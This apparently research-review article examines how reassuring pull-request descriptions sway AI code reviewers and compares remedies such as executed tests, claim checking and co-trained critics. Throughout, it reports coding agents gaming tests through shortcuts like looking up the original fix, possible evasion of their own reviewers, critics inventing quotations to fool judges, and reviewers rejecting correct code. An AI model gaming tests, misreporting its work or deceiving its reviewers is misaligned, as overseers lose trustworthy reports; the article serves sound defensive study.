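Developers can reward coding agents for passing executed tests, whose results don't depend on how the agent describes its code. Training would still reinforce the description along with the rest of a successful attempt, whatever its wording, but on average this doesn't push the wording in any particular direction. Training only on successful attempts is less safe because "all tests pass" is nearly always true in those examples. The model might therefore learn to write it every time and seldom see how to report a failure.

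Rewarding agents for passing tests also encourages other tricks. The Qwen team found that when a model was trained without monitoring, an average of 28.57% of its attempts on three benchmarks both passed the tests and used a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. With a monitor that penalised these shortcuts during training, that share fell to 0.56%, and the share of attempts that passed without shortcuts rose from 40% to 61%. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every model in the study tried to game the tests despite precautions. If no test counts the exported rows, an agent that writes the faulty loop earns full reward without persuading the reviewer.

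Training could also use AI judges that have no reason to reward the description. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instructs its grader to judge what a response does and not to treat comments and explanations as faithful. Withholding the description would be stricter and would remove the direct reward for persuasive descriptions, but an agent could still learn to write reassuring comments, or code that looks more careful than it is. A judge that operates the program is less likely to be swayed by these. When the Qwen team used a judge that clicked through web pages in a browser, the models' code stopped growing longer.

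Laboratories may also keep the reviewer that gives rewards in training separate from the one that developers use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this separation at OpenAI. The training checks can be oversensitive and have access to extra information about the task, while the released reviewer has to avoid false alarms. An agent that learned to satisfy the training reviewer wouldn't automatically satisfy the released one, although shared weaknesses could carry over because the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it for users.

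Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to evade its own review, but say there is no clean way to measure this directly. They compare how useful the reviewer's comments are on different authors' code. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of comments on people's. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. That is compatible with no evasion, but the comparison misses any defects the reviewer didn't comment on.

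A reviewer that trains alongside the coding agent can learn to recognise new tricks as they appear. In *RLAC* (2025), a fixed critic's accuracy at detecting faulty code fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the code generator learned to exploit it. Continuing to train the critic made a modest difference. Its accuracy stayed above 39%, and the generator improved by 1.8%, compared with 0.6% with the fixed critic.

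Kenton and colleagues tested a similar idea on their mathematics problems. A second copy of the model criticised each solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected that solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the share of correct answers reached about 75% and stayed there. Training that rewarded correct answers directly reached 77%. A critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver gave no benefit in preliminary tests.

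Critics can also learn to persuade. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited its comments to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. An AI code reviewer trained this way might block a correct export function by describing a bug that doesn't exist.

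## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

The best-supported remedy is to have a separate model call check each claim that accompanies the code before the reviewer relies on it. In one experiment, this recovered 12 points of lost detection in one model and about half that in another, though the smaller gain may be due to chance. Telling the reviewer to ignore the description is cheaper but much less reliable. Test results don't depend on the description, but someone still has to decide what the code should do. Several of these remedies also make reviewers reject more correct code, which can do more harm than the defects they catch would have done.

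### Telling the reviewer to ignore the context

Shahriar and colleagues tested warnings in the reviewer's instructions. They simulated a review tool and put flawed code in a forged pull request that named a well-known maintainer as the author, included a remark that false alarms cause delays, and listed checks the code had supposedly passed. Unlike in their main experiment, the reassuring text was in the fields that a submitter fills in. The remark about delays alone made the three commercial models pass 25% to 33% of the flaws they had caught without any such text.

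They then added one of two warnings. The short one told the model to assess the code only on its logic. The detailed one listed the titles, descriptions, commit messages and other fields, explained that the submitter writes all of them, and told the model not to infer safety from any of them. The table shows how many flaws each model let through, after catching them earlier, when it saw the whole forged pull request.

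| Model | No warning | Short warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 88% | 88% |

With the detailed warning, GPT and Gemini passed far fewer flaws, but Claude passed more, and the reason is unknown. Each of the five open-weight models still passed at least 39% of the flaws.

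Even the good results may overstate the benefit. The measure covers only flawed code, so a warning that made GPT flag everything would score perfectly, and GPT already flagged most of the harmless snippets under a neutral prompt. But some of the remaining 9% may be verdicts that would have changed on a second run anyway.

Liu and Gao got a similar result when they changed the wording of prompts containing the false code-analyser notes described earlier. Their most promising instruction presented each reassuring note as a claim to verify instead of a fact. With false assurances in the prompt, it raised the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek's chat model detected from 64% to 82%. On functions the researchers hadn't used before, the share rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. They had chosen this instruction because it did best of the four kinds of presentation they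 compared on the first set, so part of its gain there was probably luck.

### Hiding the description, at least at first

The loss depends on what the operator removes. In a reply to conference reviewers, Shahriar and colleagues point out that author and branch names are easy to drop because they contribute little to a review. But these names were generally the least influential part of the forged pull request. Descriptions and the longer text of commit messages had more influence, but they are where authors explain a change's purpose and assumptions. Even names are sometimes needed, as Google's engineers found when they reviewed anonymous code.

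Liu and Gao measured a loss of this kind when they deleted every reassuring note and kept the warnings. In the condition where all the notes were true, the DeepSeek model's detection rate for vulnerable functions fell by 10 percentage points. Deleting the false assurances didn't restore detection, perhaps because the true warnings they had replaced were still missing.

A compromise is to review the code first and read the description afterwards. Shahriar and colleagues suggest hiding the description while the model judges security and showing it when the model judges whether the code does what its author intended. They haven't tested this. In the nearest test, Liu and Gao had a model audit a function without any notes, then reconsider after seeing the notes in a second turn. True notes became somewhat more useful, raising accuracy by 5 points. Accuracy with false assurances also rose by 5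 points, but that gain was not clearly more than chance.

Having the reviewer read the description second probably isn't enough. In a pilot study, Liu and Gao saw the model abandon its own correct judgments in favour of a note, and a reviewer could do the same with a description. A stricter version would let the reviewer withdraw a finding on the second pass only if it can cite code or a test result. This rule seems sensible, but it is an inference from these results and still needs testing.

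### Checking the claims one by one

The remedy that worked best for Liu and Gao was to have the model check claims and reach its verdict in separate calls. In the first call, the model receives the code and the notes and marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, quoting the line of code that decides it. In the second, it reviews the code with the confirmed claims and a separate list of the refuted ones.

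The researchers chose this method using one set of functions, then ran it once, unchanged, on 300 new pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. With false assurances present, the DeepSeek model's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%. It caught 23 vulnerable functions it had missed without the method and missed 6 it had caught, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Its accuracy with true notes didn't change. An older Qwen model's detection rate rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but both changes could be chance.

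Showing the model a list of the contradicted claims seems to help. In the earlier comparison, withholding the refuted claims without telling the model raised detection by 6 points, and showing them as refuted raised it by 13. Printing the relevant source line beside a false note wasn't enough, because the model didn't use the contradiction unless it was asked to check in a separate call.

This method doubles the number of model calls, although the first is short. The checker also wrongly refuted 2% of the true assurances and 45% of the true warnings. In a pull request, it might dismiss an honest admission such as "this doesn't handle empty lists yet", so it would be safer to pass the author's warnings to the reviewer unchecked.

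A pull request's claim about what a function does can be compared with the function, but "all tests pass" should be compared with the CI server's record, and "restores the old behaviour" with the project's history. Phrases such as "small, safe cleanup" contain almost nothing to check, so the checker should leave them out of what it passes on. Liu and Gao cite a 2026 study of deceptive comments in which isolating the code from unverifiable comments protected reviewers better than telling them to distrust the comments.

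The list of claims should not replace an open search for defects, because the submitter chose what to mention. A description of the export change could contain five true statements about formatting and none about the number of rows. A small pilot by Liu and Gao suggests that models can make this mistake. When the model worked through a checklist of the analyser's facts, it judged only 5 or 6 of 30 pairs correctly, compared with 10 in a plain review, because it was more likely to call the code safe after finishing the list. Reviewers of any kind could plausibly make the same mistake.

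### A fresh context or a second reviewer

Starting the review in a new conversation takes little extra work and removes most of the leniency that models show towards code they have just written. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), for example, three reviewers work in parallel, and each receives only the original request, the proposed change and the review instructions. They don't see each other's output, so an early approval can't influence the others. Another model then weighs their evidence instead of counting votes, and the author revises the change for at most two rounds.

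Giving reviewers the original request is useful because the person who wanted the change wrote it before the code existed, so it states a purpose without defending a particular solution. A request that only says "fix the export" won't help much, and the reviewer also won't see any decisions that the person and the coding agent made later in their conversation.

Review by a second model costs more, and its benefit depends heavily on which models are used. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues on programming problems, having Claude Opus 4.7 review GPT-5.5's drafts added $0.25 and 74 seconds per problem, or about $1.40 per additional working program. GPT's reviews of its own drafts improved fewer programs but cost about $0.95 per additional working program. Claude's reviews of its own drafts added $0.16 and 50 seconds per problem and produced no net improvement.

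Two reviewers who read the same description are also less independent than they seem. Suppose each misses 20% of defects. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of defects, but if a persuasive description causes the misses, the second reviewer may miss nearly everything the first did. Withholding the description from one reviewer would be an easy way to make their misses less alike. A second reviewer also adds false alarms if either can block a merge. If each wrongly flags 20% of sound changes and their false alarms are unrelated, together they will block 36% of sound changes.

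### Tests, static analysis and proofs

A test that exports three records and counts the rows will fail on the faulty loop no matter how well the submitter describes the code. Running tests is therefore the strongest protection against framing, but only for the behaviour they check.

The choice of tests can reintroduce the submitter's influence. An agent that believes the last row is surplus may write a test that expects two rows from three records, and the faulty change will pass it. Important tests should therefore come from the original request, or from a reviewer that hasn't read the description yet. Running the same inputs through the old and new versions of the program also helps, because it reveals changes in behaviour that nobody thought to test, though it doesn't show which version is right.

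Writing tests without running them is a much weaker remedy. Moon and colleagues changed only the prompt, asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before it judged Python programs, so the model had to work out the test results itself. The table shows what happened when they added the comment "correct code" to faulty programs.

| Instructions | Faulty programs approved, no comment | Faulty programs approved, with "correct code" |
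|---|---|---|
| Judge the program | 37% | 48% |
| Write test cases, then judge | 30% | 37% |

The comment had a smaller effect when the model wrote tests first. But the model rejected 36% of the correct programs, up from 20%, and its overall accuracy on programs without comments fell from 71.6% to 66.75%. The model is from early 2025, and a current agent can run the tests it writes, so these results aren't evidence against letting reviewers execute code.

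Static analysis can search every path through a function for known kinds of error, such as reading beyond the end of a list. It probably wouldn't flag the export change, which leaves out the last customer, because stopping one item early is valid Python whatever the list contains.

Feeding an analyser's results to an AI reviewer may also add little. In Liu and Gao's experiment, true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain. When the DeepSeek model explained what short Python programs do in their pilot, none of its 337 checked claims about program structure was wrong. Its mistakes when auditing code were mostly omissions and poor judgments. This may explain the small gain, since a list of facts about structure doesn't correct such mistakes. A team can still let the analyser block a merge without asking the AI reviewer to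 interpret the result.

A machine-checked proof goes further than a test because it shows that the code meets a written specification for every input the specification allows. A program checks each step, so confident prose can't make an invalid proof pass, but the proof is only as useful as its specification. For example, one could prove that the faulty export function never reads outside the list, and that proof wouldn't reveal the fault. An attempt to prove that the file contains one row for every record would fail. If the coding agent also writes the specification, the reviewer has to judge whether the specification describes what the user wanted, and the agent's explanation may sway that judgment.

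### The export change in two passes

Suppose the original request was to tidy up the export module. In the first pass, the reviewer gets this request, the diff and the repository, but no title, description or author's name. It must first write down how the program's behaviour changes, so it runs both versions on lists of zero, one and three records. The old version writes zero, one and three rows, and the new version writes zero, zero and two. The reviewer then reads the code that builds the list, finds that the list contains only customer records, and notes that the last customer will be missing from every export.

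In the second pass, it receives the reassuring description and checks each claim.

| Claim | Evidence to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The old loop had an off-by-one error | Run of the old version, past bug reports | All three records appeared, and nobody had reported an extra row |
| The new loop fixes it | Run of the new version | One of three records is missing |
| All tests pass | CI record | True |

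The last claim is true, but it reassures only someone who doesn't know about the missing record. The change loses a record and every test still passes, so no test checks for that record. The reviewer keeps its objection and asks for a test that counts rows. The review would have been the same if the description had also mentioned that the author maintains the export module, because no finding depends on that.

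A reviewer following the same procedure should approve the same diff in a project where the last row really is a total. The reviewer might raise the same objection in the first pass. In the second, the reviewer would read in the description that the new loop stops before the total, and could confirm this in the code that builds the list. With three customers and a total, the new version correctly writes three rows. If the only evidence for the total were a remark in a private conversation, the reviewer couldn't confirm it and would have to ask a person, which would delay some sound changes.

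Two passes work well here because the diff is two lines long. In a change of several thousand lines, a reviewer also uses the description to find where to look, and would not have it during the first pass. A team might give the reviewer a neutral list of the changed files and functions, generated by a program rather than the submitter.

### When the reviewer rejects code that is right

A reviewer can avoid every false approval by approving nothing, so any remedy must also be tested on correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that older models rejected many programs labelled correct on the larger of the two benchmarks discussed earlier. They rejected more when they had to explain a rejection and propose a fix than when they gave only a yes or no. The rate rose from 59% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 35% to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 61% to 74% for Mistral Small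 3.1.

More elaborate prompts didn't always make models stricter. Asking Mistral for an explanation but no fix lowered its wrongful rejections to 48%. Asking for a fix may suggest that the code needs repair, but the results are too mixed to say that explanations generally cause wrongful rejections.

In about 48% of its explanations for 4,190 wrongful rejections, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example that would show it. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, and in 12% it misread an actual requirement. In 13%, it objected to a nonexistent boundary error, such as a loop that supposedly ran once too often. A reviewer made more suspicious of loops like the one in our export function would probably catch more real boundary errors but also report more that don't exist.

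These rates overstate the problem today, since Farrag's late-2026 reviewers rejected only 3.7% of correct programs. But a reviewer would have more room to invent requirements in changes larger than Farrag's short exercises.

Jin and Chen tested a filter that uses the reviewing model's proposed repair to correct wrongful rejections. When the model rejects a program and supplies a repaired version, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. If both pass and behave the same way, the repair was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to approval. It does the same if only the original passes. If only the repair passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model may judge the program again, up to a limit.

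Averaged over five models, the filter cut wrongful rejections from 69% to 29% on the larger benchmark and from 55% to 16% on the smaller one. False approvals usually rose, but by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The filter would probably do less well in a real project, which has no ready-made tests for the behaviour of each new change. If the only tests of the export function checked that a file appeared, the faulty loop and the repaired one would both pass, and the filter would overturn a correct rejection.

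### The price of a stricter reviewer

Because most changes are sound, a small rise in the false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than extra catches. Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, of which 50 are defective, and a stricter reviewer raises recall from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate from 20% to 30%. The stricter reviewer catches 5 more defective changes but wrongly flags 95 more sound ones.

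| Reviewer | Defects caught | Defects missed | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| Stricter | 45 | 5 | 285 | 14% |

The stricter reviewer misses half as many defects, but that amounts to only 5 more caught, and it raises 95 more false alarms, or 19 for each additional defect. If somebody needs 15 minutes to settle each false alarm, the extra ones take nearly 24 hours, or almost five hours per additional defect. That time is worthwhile for a defect that would have deleted customers' data, but not for one that would have misspelt a log message.

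The trade-off gets worse as defects become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes were defective, the stricter reviewer would catch one more defect and raise 99 more false alarms. It therefore makes sense to reserve the strict settings for changes that are likely to be faulty or would do serious damage if they were, such as those that affect payments or passwords.

Besides taking up time, a false alarm may lead a coding agent to rewrite code that worked, much as GPT did when it reviewed Claude's programs. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether a change needs any intervention, and to keep the author's structure when in doubt.

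Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer cite the requirement that the code violates and give an input that produces the wrong result. This is easy for the export change, where three records go in and two come out. This rule should remove many vague objections, but it would also suppress some real ones, since a bug that appears only when two tasks run in a certain order can be hard to demonstrate. The reviewer could still report such concerns as comments that don't block the merge.

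### How a team can test its own reviewer

The effects vary so much between models that a team can't use these results to predict how its own reviewer will behave. But the experiment is simple enough for the team to repeat. It needs a collection of defective and sound changes, with at least two descriptions of each, one plain and one reassuring. The code, review instructions and available tools should stay the same across descriptions.

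The changes should be fresh work by the team's coding agent. A reviewer that judges code in the same conversation where it wrote the code can look much better on stored examples than on fresh work, as the self-attribution experiments showed. The team can collect suitable changes by giving the agent tasks with hidden tests and keeping both the passing and failing attempts. Hidden tests miss some defects, so a person should read a sample of the passing changes that the reviewer rejects. If the agent normally reviews its work before leaving the conversation, it should also do so in the test.

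The agent's own description is worth adding as a third version, because researchers' reassuring sentences may be more or less persuasive than what the agent writes. For a few changes whose correctness depends on their purpose, the team should also include a true explanation, like the one about the summary row. If a remedy makes the reviewer reject those changes despite the explanation, it has removed useful information along with the persuasion.

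Each version needs several runs so that the team can tell an effect of the description from ordinary variation, but more runs don't make up for too few changes. Suppose that, among 50 defective changes, the reviewer misses 7 with the reassuring description that it caught with the plain one, and catches 2 that it had missed. Recall falls by 10 points, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.18, so the fall could easily be chance. The same 10-point fall among 200 defective changes, with 28 newly missed and 8 newly caught, gives p ≈ 0.001.

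An objection should count as a catch only if it identifies the real defect. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a practical way to score this. A program first checks whether the reviewer's comment refers to the right file, falls within five lines of the known defect and describes a compatible type of problem. This settles about 70% of cases, and a language model judges the unclear ones. That model shouldn't see the pull request's description, which could sway it too. A person should also check some of the matches, because a comment can point to the right place but misidentify the defect. When GPT-4o correctly rejected faulty programs in Jin and Chen's experiment, its explanations almost always described the symptom correctly but identified the type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases.

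The team can then compare recall and the false positive rate under each description. If the reassuring description lowers both, it has probably raised the threshold for flagging a defect. Lowering that threshold may recover the missed defects, but would add the false positives calculated above. If the description lowers only recall, checking claims separately or running more tests is a better option.

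Teams that try several remedies should choose among them on one part of the collection and test the winner once on the rest. The gain from Liu and Gao's best instruction, for example, shrank from 18 points to 7 on new functions. Teams also have to repeat the test when they change the model behind the coding agent, even if the reviewer stays the same, because the new agent will make different mistakes and describe them differently.
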